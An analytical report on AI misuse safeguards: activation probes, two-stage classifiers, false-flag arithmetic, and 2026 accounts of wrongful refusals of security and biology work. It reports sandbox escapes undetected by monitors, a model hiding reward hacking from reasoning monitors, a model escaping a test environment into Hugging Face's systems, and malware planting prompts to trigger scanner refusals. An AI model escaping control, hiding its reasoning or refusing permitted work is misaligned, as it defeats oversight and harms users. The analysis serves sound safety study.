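AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated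 steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

These findings strengthen the case for reading activations, especially when the model itself may be pursuing a harmful aim. Such a model might plan without writing its reasoning down and then take a few actions that look ordinary, leaving a text monitor with little evidence until the harm is done. Activations might provide the only early warning.

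These results give less support for using internal computation to block a user's request. Even if a model works out an attack without writing down its reasoning, the help has to reach the user in a form the user can understand, so a classifier that sees the whole conversation still has text to judge. The exception is disguised help, such as an answer in cipher. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down may also lose less accuracy when it has to write in cipher. This is speculative but plausible, and it would make disguise more useful to attackers and weaken text checks on misuse too.

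Evidence that text monitoring is getting worse doesn't show that probes are good. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything must do the work somewhere in its activations, but a company that wants to rely on a probe still has to show that the probe can find that work.

### Blocking on a signal and training against it

Blocking an answer because an internal signal scores high doesn't change the model's weights, though users may learn to phrase things differently. A company that can read the signal may also be tempted to train the model to produce low scores. This does change the model, and the easiest change for it to learn may be one that hides the problem.

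Google has measured something like this in a model's written reasoning. It analyzed a small existing training run, which was not part of any released model, to estimate the effect of training on such reasoning, according to a passage of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). In that run, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task) also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

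During training, the model's reasoning used words related to shortcuts 61% less often, while features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In that case, anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

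Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. But these results come from one small run, and the numbers could be quite different in a larger model.

The same pressure could act on activations. If training rewarded low probe scores, a model could earn the reward by giving less help with harmful requests, or by computing the same help in a form the probe misreads. Duan's experiments suggest the second outcome would not be hard to produce. After ordinary fine-tuning, which did not reward evasion, old probes often misread information that new probes could still find.

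The comparison is limited because a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning, but it cannot give harmful help without computing that help somewhere. Training against one probe might just move the signal to where a different probe could find it. Google's result is a good reason for caution with activations, but a poor guide to how large the effect would be there.

Some researchers deliberately train models on internal signals. Cunningham and colleagues mention methods such as short-circuiting, which fine-tune a model using a measure of error calculated from its internals. This may well make a model safer, but a company that trains on a probe's scores can no longer treat a low score from that probe as independent evidence of safety. It would need to keep another probe out of training to check the result.

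A probe used for blocking can also indirectly shape later models, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should. A company might collect the conversations that the probe blocked, label them as failures and train the next model on them, or it might choose whichever candidate model the probe flags least. Safe-completion training carries less of this risk because the two models that determine the reward read only the request and the final answer.

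## Measurements from deployed systems: refusing, pausing and escalating

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all described systems in which a probe that uses little compute does the first screening and a slower check decides some or all of the suspicious cases. Their published figures suggest that the second step saves many people from being refused, but don't show how many of the remaining refusals are mistakes.

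### Anthropic's two-stage check

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 works in four steps.

1. As Claude writes, a linear probe scores each token and keeps a running average.
2. While the score stays under a threshold, the answer continues and no other classifier runs.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.
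4. The system combines the two scores. If the result is over a second threshold, it refuses, and the user gets no more of the answer.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the system made these decisions on live traffic without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Refusing everything the probe escalated would therefore have stopped about 110 times as many exchanges. This comparison overstates the second stage's benefit a little, because a company without one would set a higher threshold for its probe, though it would then miss more attacks. The second stage lets a company keep a very sensitive first screen without refusing every harmless exchange the screen flags.

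Relying on the probe alone would also have shifted refusals toward scientists. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the text classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. They don't report how much more often.

Anthropic compares the second stage to escalating a request to a manager. If so, it is a manager who must give the junior employee's opinion 55% of the weight. Suppose the probe's total, before the sigmoid turns it into a score, is 4, and the text classifier's is −3. On their own, these would give scores of 0.98 and 0.05. The combined total is

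0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−3) = 0.85

which gives a score of 0.70. The text classifier would almost certainly have let this exchange through, but the combination might not. And since every exchange at this stage got there because of a high probe score, the same evidence counts twice.

The final system had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts by testers. The two-stage version without a probe had five in 569,000. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 failures, so the comparison is very weak evidence that the probe made Claude safer. The final system also refused slightly more traffic, 0.050% against 0.036%, but it clearly cut the computing needed for the safeguard to about an eighth. That saving matters to a company deciding whether it can afford to screen everyone, but it justifies a refusal less well than added protection would.

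### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes as three models: Sol, the most capable, then Terra and Luna. For higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs activation classifiers that can trigger the pause described earlier, which stops the answer while a second check determines whether it may resume.

The second reviewer, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, is a language model trained to sort answers into threat categories and block high-risk answers. It also receives exchanges flagged by a fast classifier that scans every conversation for topics related to biological and chemical weapons or computer attacks. In Sol and Terra, this classifier is partly based on activations.

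OpenAI says it uses the activation score only to decide whether the reviewer examines an answer. This design is closer to Anthropic's image of a manager than Anthropic's own system is. It is also easier to justify to the malware analyst, because a model that works with written categories has at least judged the content before anyone loses an answer. The reviewer may still find it hard to judge well, since an early pause leaves it with an unfinished answer.

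In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user sees a notice that the request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. If the checks block the response, the user sees the message "This content can't be shown", according to OpenAI's help page. The user may also be able to send the same request to Luna, which does not use the pause but is still covered by the topic classifier and the safety reasoner. This option is a sensible way to limit the harm of a mistaken block, because if the danger comes from what the strongest model can do, the company can withhold that extra ability without refusing the whole subject. It helps the teacher with the phishing lesson, who needs only a competent email, much more than an analyst with a difficult piece of malware.

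OpenAI reports that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this can cause friction for harmless users. Because the figure counts potentially harmful activity, it doesn't show how much more misuse the safeguards stop. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 100 exchanges, half of them harmful, and the new ones block 1,000. If 500 of those are harmful, the new safeguards stop ten times as much misuse, but if only 60 are, they stop ten more harmful exchanges and wrongly block 890 more harmless ones.

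The other figures mostly measure what the system catches. On difficult test examples, it flagged 94.8% of the high-risk material in biology and 80.6% in computer security, but OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these results. These results also don't measure how well the system resists determined attackers. In every round of testing before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cyber requests, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety reasoner's written reasoning, which real attackers can't, and OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported. But the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The safeguard may still stop many less skilled attackers, but the case for making honest users wait is weaker than it looks from the detection figures.

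OpenAI kept the pause for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the model for both kinds of mistake. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The test counted the model's own refusals as well as blocks, so we can't tell how much of either change came from probes.

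The design has probably become stricter since then. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, that OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI also adjusted what the new models refuse after finding that they were less resistant to jailbreaks.

### Google's middle band

Kramár and colleagues, whose research is behind Google's Gemini probes, tested the two-threshold design described earlier, in which only cases with middling probe scores go to a language model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending about 8% of cases to the language model led to fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. In choosing thresholds, they gave the most weight to harmless prompts wrongly flagged.

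But this design does not recheck the probe's confident mistakes. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, a very high score leads to a further check, while here it decides the outcome. If the probe has learned to react to the wording of phishing emails, the teacher's request may score so high that no other model reviews it. Kramár and colleagues tested prepared sets of prompts, so they did not measure how often this happens to Gemini's users. They also acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

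### Why most flags can be wrong

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate probe can be wrong nearly every time it flags an exchange. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of a million exchanges are harmful, and the probe catches 93% of those but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 9 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. Only 0.2% of the flagged exchanges would be harmful, so if the system refused every flagged exchange, it would wrongly refuse more than 500 harmless ones for each harmful one it stopped.

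A second check that keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones would leave about 8 harmful exchanges and 50 harmless ones, raising the harmful share to about 14%. Most refusals would still be mistakes, but 4,950 fewer harmless exchanges would be refused. The table shows how much the result depends on how common misuse is.

| Harmful exchanges per million | True flags | False flags | Harmful share of flags | Harmful share after second check |
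|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 100 | 93 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 930 | 4,995 | 16% | 94% |

The same safeguard would be mostly wrong in the first row and mostly right in the last. A company can't use laboratory tests to find out which row it is in, because those tests use whatever mix of harmful and harmless examples the researchers put together.

In the first row, the second check also lets through about one more harmful exchange per million than refusing at once would, but it spares 4,950 people a refusal. By the expected-cost rule described earlier, this is worthwhile unless the harm is more than about 5,300 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, leaving aside the downsides of the check itself.

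The improvement to 14% assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both react to the same alarming vocabulary, the second check might keep 20% of the false flags instead of 1%. About 1,000 harmless exchanges would then remain, and fewer than 1% of the refusals would be correct. Cunningham and colleagues found limited overlap between the mistakes of their probe and those of text classifiers, which is encouraging, but they measured it on attempted attacks. Evidence is needed on whether the probe and the text classifier wrongly flag the same harmless questions. Giving the probe's score 55% of the weight in the final decision makes such shared mistakes more likely.

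### The difference between refusing and escalating

A pharmacist can be justified in phoning a doctor about an odd prescription before deciding whether to fill it, even if nearly every such prescription turns out to be fine, because the call requires only a good reason to check. Turning the patient away requires a good reason to think that this prescription is dangerous. Similarly, a flag that is right 0.2% of the time can easily justify a further check, but for most harms it is far from enough to justify a refusal.

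The main moral difference between refusal and escalation is what a mistake does to the user. A wrongful refusal denies them an answer on weak evidence, whereas a wrongful escalation may delay them by only a few seconds, and the second check exists partly to protect them from the first check's mistakes. So a company can defend a much lower threshold for escalation than for refusal, and the fact that most escalated exchanges are harmless is not by itself an objection.

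The defence works only if the second check can disagree with the probe. If it nearly always upheld the probe, escalation would amount to a delayed refusal. In Anthropic's month of live traffic, the second stage would have cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated, so it clearly could disagree. But that rate does not show that the remaining 1% deserved a refusal.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that access to a model may be temporarily limited while the company reviews suspicious activity. Someone who needs the model that afternoon is in effect refused, even if the review later clears them.

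### What a flag rate leaves out

Companies often publish a flag rate, the share of all exchanges that a system flags. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the share of those that the system catches, and f the false positive rate, then

flag rate = π × d + (1 − π) × f

The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the system wrongly flags. When harm is very rare, this rate is almost equal to the flag rate. In the invented example, the false positive rate is 0.5% and the flag rate is 0.501%. The two differ more when a large share of the flagged exchanges are actually harmful.

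Anthropic's publications confuse the overall refusal rate with the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, while the company's summary describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If 490 of the 500 refusals per million queries were mistakes, the summary is close enough. If 400 of them stopped real attacks, the false positive rate was only 0.01%, and the summary makes the system look worse than it is. A blocked user would care about a third quantity, the share of refusals that were wrong. That share is 98% in the first case and 20% in the second, and both are compatible with the 0.05% figure.

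An average also doesn't show who receives the flags. If people working in biology and chemistry sent 1% of all exchanges and received every one of the refusals, their refusal rate would be 5%, a hundred times the average. A low overall rate therefore doesn't rule out the problem reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), that many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

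Flag rates also depend on whether they are counted per query or per session. Tech Jack Solutions, relying on secondary accounts, reports an Anthropic figure that Claude Fable 5's safety classifier triggers a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared with the rate of 0.05% of queries without knowing how many queries the sessions contained. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of setting off the classifier, just under 5% of sessions with 100 queries would be affected. The Fable figure doesn't separate correct flags from mistaken ones either.

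Even a published false positive rate would depend on what the company counts as harmful. OpenAI restricts some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, for anyone without special access. If a vaccine researcher without that access asks for such help and the system blocks it, the company would not count the block as a false positive, because the system followed the policy.

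OpenAI's tests give some idea of how much legitimate work such a policy can affect. With the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of a security flaw. With Daybreak Blue, a less restricted form of access for approved defenders, it completed 92%. For cyber red-teaming, in which defenders attack a system to test it, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Most of these failures were presumably intended, but they still count against the safeguard in judging whether it is worthwhile, because defenders use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first.

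OpenAI left details out of its public account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards because they might help attackers, which is reasonable for details such as exact thresholds. Attackers seem less likely to benefit from knowing what share of sampled refusals were mistakes, how often the second check overruled the first, or how long a typical pause lasted. OpenAI's account of its GPT-5.6 monitoring includes none of these figures, and Cunningham and colleagues give no breakdown of the refusals in their month of traffic.

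To measure the share of mistaken refusals, a company could have specialists read a random sample of the exchanges that its system refused. It could also let the model finish some of the blocked answers where no user would see them. OpenAI did something similar before releasing Sol, to forecast how often the model would break its content rules. It took past conversations from ChatGPT users who had allowed the company to use their data, had Sol write a new last reply, and labelled the results automatically. When OpenAI checked the method on an older model, the forecasts were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the real rates. A company could use the same method on blocked exchanges to estimate how often the missing answer would have been harmless, but someone would have to read or process conversations that users may have thought were private.

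### Delay and privacy

The probe itself adds little delay. In *Undercurrent* (2026), a description of open-source software for running probes on live models, Khatri estimates the delay per token as roughly m × (c + t), where m is the number of readings, c the time to copy the activations and t the time the probe takes. With one reading per token at 0.3 milliseconds each, an answer of 1,000 tokens arrives about 0.3 seconds late.

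Waiting for a second model takes longer, and the delays can add up. When an account has sent many requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky, these checks may temporarily run on every request to Sol or Terra, including those unrelated to security or biology. If the malware analyst's AI agent makes 400 requests in a session and each check takes five seconds, the session lasts about 33 minutes longer. New requests about malware can extend the period of extra checks, so someone who does this work every day may rarely be free of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Khatri found that in one common type of server, waiting for a probe on one request delays every request the server is processing at the same time, which can include other people's.

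*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a commentary on the models' preview, predicted that engineers on legitimate projects would face paused output and account reviews as well as refusals. Such reviews raise a privacy concern. A probe reduces a conversation to a score, and the second check, by a language model, is also automated, so many users would mind these steps less than a person reading their messages. OpenAI says that accounts over certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one. At Anthropic's escalation rate, 55,000 exchanges per million go to the second stage, and the system classifies nearly all of them as harmless. If the company stores those exchanges separately, a mild measure will have produced a large collection of private conversations about sensitive subjects.

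A company can reduce this risk by deleting what the second check clears. Khatri's software, for example, records the size and type of the activations instead of the activations themselves, and by default removes the user's prompt from reports it sends to outside systems. But deleting records makes decisions harder to explain. OpenAI promises some customers that it will keep none of their data, so it can't always give detailed reasons when its separate monitor for misbehaving agents pauses or ends a conversation. Users may have to choose between complete privacy and a full explanation, and it would be better for them to make that choice than for the company to make it.

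### When the probe itself fails

Probes run on ordinary software, which crashes and stalls. The company has to decide in advance whether to send an answer when the probe returns no score. Engineers call sending it "failing open" and blocking it "failing closed".

Khatri's software makes operators choose what happens when a probe crashes or exceeds its time limit. They can set this limit to a quarter of a second, for example. Khatri suggests failing open, which lets text through unchecked, for probes that monitor quality, and failing closed, which cuts the answer off, for safety checks where unchecked text would be worse. If a probe keeps timing out and the system fails open, it could wait a quarter of a second at every token, or more than four minutes over 1,000 tokens. So by default, after five failures in a row, the software drops the time limit, goes back to waiting for the probe, and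 alerts the operators.

Failing closed is easy to defend for one answer but much harder to defend for a whole service. If the probe is down for a million exchanges, 10 of them harmful, blocking everything stops those 10 but also refuses 999,990 harmless ones. For this to be justified under the expected-cost rule, each harmful exchange would have to be at least about 100,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Failing open is also risky because an attacker who learned to stall the probe could switch off the safeguard at will.

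How dangerous that is depends on what protection remains. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version of the model that ran with its separate biological classifiers turned off. In a test of requests for help evading the screening of dangerous biological material, an early variant rarely refused. Every variant with the full safeguards refused, and after SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. If the classifiers had failed open on the early variant, almost nothing else would have stopped it from answering that kind of request. A company can't safely assume that a model's own training will make up for a missing probe unless it has tested the model with the probe switched off.

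The choice need not be the same for every subject. A company could send all traffic to its text classifier until the probe recovers, which would cost more but refuse few people. If it couldn't afford that, it could hold back only answers about dangerous pathogens, or have a weaker model answer those questions. The phishing lesson would then go ahead during an outage, but someone with a detailed question about growing a virus would have to wait or use the weaker model. A timeout is also no evidence about the person whose request was running, so the company should not count it as a flag against their account.

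## Reports from security teachers, analysts and defenders who were blocked

A company's records show which exchanges its safeguards stopped, but usually not what the user needed the answer for or how they managed without it. Only users can supply that information, and in 2026 engineers, scientists and incident responders publicly described such blocks. Their accounts are some of the best evidence of the harm wrongful refusals do. These accounts can't show how common wrongful refusals are, because people who get their answers seldom write about it. They also rarely establish whether a probe, a text classifier or the model's own training caused the block, since the user may see much the same message in each case.

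### Students and teachers

The most systematic evidence concerns students. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students had permission to do everything the competition asked of them, but by an automatic count the models refused 12.2% of the requests or answered too vaguely to be useful. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open model Llama 3.3.

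The models, which date from 2024, refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weaknesses) and 34.3% of requests to analyze malware, but none about reading logs. The researchers found the refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help", which suggests the refusals came from the models' own training rather than a probe or a separate classifier. The rates are therefore weak evidence about internal blocking or about current models, but the experiments on probes showed a similar pattern.

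Requests containing one of eleven alarming words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups equivalent in meaning, but they seem to have compared different requests, so part of the gap may come from what the students were asking for. The published percentages also imply that only about 125 requests contained one of the words, and that these account for roughly 38 of the 291 refusals, so the words can explain only a small share of them. A measure of each request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than particular words did.

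Saying that the work was authorized seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those mentions and kept the technical content, the rate fell to 13.7%. One possible reason is that attackers often claim to be security researchers, so models learn to associate the claim with harmful requests. The models refused 50% of requests that had both an alarming word and a claim of authorization, but that figure appears to be based on only about ten requests.

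The automatic count was also imprecise. In a sample of 200 answers, it classed 50% as refusals, while human readers classed 35% as refusals. The reported agreement between the two implies that about a third of the answers it counted as refusals were not, and that about one in twenty of the remaining answers were refusals it had missed. If those shares held for the whole collection, the errors would roughly cancel out and the overall rate would stay near 12%, but the rates for single tasks could be quite inaccurate.

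Campbell and colleagues know of no earlier data set of this kind from a real event. CyberSecEval 2 had measured false refusals on artificial security challenges. FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark of risks to national security and public safety, covers over-refusal and successful jailbreaks.

There is little evidence about teachers themselves. One request in the study apparently came from someone running a try-out for competitors, who wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, "to train our cyber athletes". Llama refused, then gave a full answer to a slightly reworded version. The tool would work just as well for an attacker, so there was some reason to refuse, but rewording the request did not make the tool less dangerous.

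Company policy partly determines what a teacher should expect today. Anthropic has published a list of what the security classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model should stop.

| Category | Intended treatment | Examples that bear on teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Allow | Certifications, security awareness training, taking malware apart to study it |
| Low-risk dual-use | Allow many, block a large fraction | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find |
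| High-risk dual-use | Block for now | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Prohibited | Block | Debugging malware, phishing that delivers malware |
| Outside these classifiers | Left to other safeguards, or allowed | Scams and trickery that involve no malware |

The teacher's phishing lesson could fall into several of these rows. An awareness course is benign, a fake email without malware may be outside the classifiers' scope, and one with a malicious attachment is prohibited whatever its purpose. A student learning penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's consent to find its weaknesses, is worse off because much of the course falls in the row that Anthropic blocks and a beginner has no professional record to point to.

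Requests in the benign row can also be blocked. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop some requests it would prefer to allow, because a request that is probably harmless might still be harmful. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A block on an awareness lesson can therefore be a false positive that the company foresaw and accepted. The teacher can probably write a sample email by hand, so the loss is small each time. A student may lose more, because a beginner can't easily tell a forbidden question from a badly worded one.

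### A greeting, a protein and a résumé

Users began complaining about Fable 5 almost as soon as Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. Claburn (2026) collected several complaints the next day in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the safeguards switched nearly every session to a weaker model on the first turn, including one where the only input was "hello!". Another user could not get help editing the résumé of an application security architect. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz found that the word "cancer" set off the biology safeguard.

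Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger a block. A journalist's question, "What is protein?", also led to a downgrade, although the same question got a normal answer days later, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

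These cases don't all show the same kind of failure. The blocks on "cancer" and "protein" followed from a deliberately broad rule: at launch, Anthropic sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The blocked résumé looks like an ordinary mistake about wording. The blocked greeting is harder to explain, since nothing in the word itself should trigger a block. The cause could have been text that the coding tool added to the session, a software fault or some feature of the account.

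In all these cases the likely cause is a classifier rather than Claude's own training, because Anthropic says separate AI systems trigger the switch to Opus 4.8. It also says those systems extend its earlier safeguards, which included a probe by January 2026. A probe may well have played a part, but none of the complaints establishes that. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on a later model, Claude Opus 5, a probe reads the model's activations on every request and passes suspicious requests to a second model, which judges the text. Security requests on Opus 5 fall back to the weaker model less often than on Fable 5.

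Anthropic's figure of fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions counts all fallbacks, not only mistaken ones, and the company did not immediately answer when Claburn asked it to quantify the refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, but demanding test questions differ from typical traffic. Even a low rate of mistakes could lead to loud complaints. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users, and if safeguards wrongly stopped 1% of them, that would be 180,000 to 300,000 people.

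Complaints can understate blocking as well as exaggerate it. Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable's help with developing advanced AI models without telling users, but dropped the secrecy after an outcry. If critics had not found the plan in the model's documentation, many affected users would have had nothing to report except a disappointing answer. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's apology and a warning that users might see more false positives while the company adjusted the classifiers to new threats.

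Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, with far fewer on everyday health and educational questions. If the update gave up little protection, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. The drop alone doesn't show that they were unnecessary, because a company can also reduce fallbacks by accepting more risk.

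### Finding a flaw and testing it

In November, an engineer who writes as techtipsy asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was building. The tool found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work (techtipsy, *Fuck your AI safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's list classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, so the block was probably a mistake by the company's own standard. An experienced engineer can write a one-line fix unaided, but someone who had relied on the tool to write the product might know about the flaw and be unable to fix it.

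The same engineer, techtipsy, describes a second need that better classifiers would not meet. When somebody publishes an exploit for popular software, techtipsy wants to know whether an attacker could adapt it to techtipsy's own services. The direct way to find out is to adapt the exploit and try it, which means making a working attack. Claude refused and suggested an older model, which also resisted.

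Here the safeguard probably worked as Anthropic intended. The company blocks automatic exploit-writing because attackers can also build exploits from public reports and patches, and the resulting code would be the same in either case. A more accurate probe or text classifier would therefore block this engineer's requests more consistently. The engineer differs from an intruder in owning the service, but can only claim this in the conversation, not prove it. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for an exemption, though techtipsy objects to the wait and to handing over identity documents.

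The post doesn't establish what caused either block. The suggestion to use an older model is consistent with a classifier that switches models, but techtipsy doesn't name the model involved, and the suggestion alone can't show whether activations contributed to either block.

### In the middle of an attack

A wrongful refusal does the most harm when an attack is already under way. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), the company's responders had to review 17,600 intrusion logs and asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyze the attacker's commands and code. The models largely refused. Hugging Face's engineers complained that the safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing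 an exploit and launching one.

The responders moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Bianco says the switch delayed the response, though neither account gives the length of the delay. Bianco also points out that Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch, because running open models is its business. A hospital or school district with the same problem might have had to read the logs by hand.

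Anthropic lists both incident response and taking malware apart as benign. If the responders asked only for analysis, these refusals were mistakes by the company's own standard, and serious ones. But the reports don't establish what caused the refusals. Fable has classifiers that could have stopped the requests. Some versions of Opus had them too, but at least one, Opus 4.6, had no security classifier that blocked answers, so Opus may have refused because of its training.

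The security company ExtraHop had a similar problem in a laboratory exercise. Its team asked AI agents to investigate whether someone had exploited a known flaw in Windows, and many models refused when the request named the flaw. Most completed the task when the team instead described a server making connections it had no reason to make, and broke the work into steps. One major model still refused. Because the team changed the wording and the structure together, it is unclear which change mattered. It is also unclear what kind of safeguard was involved. The results suggest that some safeguards delay honest users, and that a patient attacker could also get around them by rewording requests.

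Bianco plausibly argues that refusals hamper incident response but gives no refusal counts, and both Cisco and ExtraHop sell security products. The accompanying advice that organizations should monitor their own refusal rates is therefore useful. A security team that recorded each request, each refusal and the minutes lost could calculate its own refusal rate and the average harm of a refusal, neither of which can be calculated from public complaints.

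### Complaints about Codex

Users of OpenAI's Codex reported similar problems on its public issue tracker. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a blog post that draws on those reports, says there were at least ten substantial complaints between April and July 2026 and cites eight by number. The complaints cover routine system administration, maintenance of a user's own code, and defensive work. One user said the classifiers for GPT-5.6 had made defensive work "operationally unusable". One complaint was that false positives had also blocked the process for getting verified access.

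The post offers a detailed theory of how the classifier works, including that a session's risk score can only go up. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and a handful of complaints is not enough to establish it. Some of the complaints also predate GPT-5.6. In the complaints about GPT-5.6's more capable versions, a probe may have caused some of the pauses, but OpenAI's safety reasoner, which judges the text, presumably made the final decision to withhold an answer.

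The best-documented episode involved a text-based check rather than a probe. Codex has a reviewer called Guardian, an AI agent that checks proposed actions against instructions written in ordinary language. On July 9 OpenAI released a version with new instructions. According to the post, Guardian then began treating the routine upload of code to a user's private storage as data theft. Four days later OpenAI restored the old instructions, and its release notes describe the problem as a prompting regression. A text-based check, like a probe, can therefore suddenly become much stricter. But OpenAI could compare the two sets of instructions and put the old ones back, which is easier than working out why a probe's weights respond to something.

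### Attackers who want a refusal

Some attackers try to exploit over-refusal. Security teams increasingly have language models read suspicious files, and an attacker who can make the model refuse to continue may get the rest of the file past it. ESET, a Slovak security company, found such an attempt in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script, which was designed to install further malware, contained a comment (a line the computer ignores when it runs the program) asking for help making a nuclear weapon.

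ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker. Markovic (2026) reported it on August 31 in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, and ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity, published *GuardBreaker* (2026) in September. Neither account shows that the comment stopped a scanner. Attackers elsewhere have tried related tricks, such as planting instructions to report a malicious file as clean, so this group was not alone in expecting an AI model to read its malware.

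Reading activations would not automatically solve this problem. A model that reads the comment will represent nuclear weapons whether a user typed the request or an attacker hid it in a file, and a probe trained mainly on users' requests could easily react to both. Opus 5's safeguards examine files and search results as well as the user's messages, and any of these can trigger a fallback. Checking them makes sense because attackers also hide real instructions in files, but it lets strangers trigger a block in somebody else's conversation. Adding a second check that can distinguish a quoted line from a request would help more than replacing the first one.

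The case also complicates the comparison of the two mistakes. Under the simple rule, a wrongful refusal counts as a fixed loss to a harmless user, but here an attacker triggers the refusal when it will do the most damage. A company whose scanner gets such a refusal should treat it as a warning and send the file to another tool or a person, since ordinary scripts very rarely contain requests for nuclear weapons. ESET's Juraj Janosik similarly recommends several independent layers of detection, some of which may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

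### Open models and the misuse prevented

Many defenders conclude that blocking hurts them more than it hurts attackers. According to techtipsy, criminals simply use models without safeguards. Bianco adds that attackers can download capable models with few restrictions or remove the safety training from others, and says that state-backed groups moved to models on their own machines after companies banned them. Defenders who depend on a commercial service cannot switch so easily. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that safeguards on the leading companies' models won't work in the long term because open models, especially several working together, are just as good and still improving.

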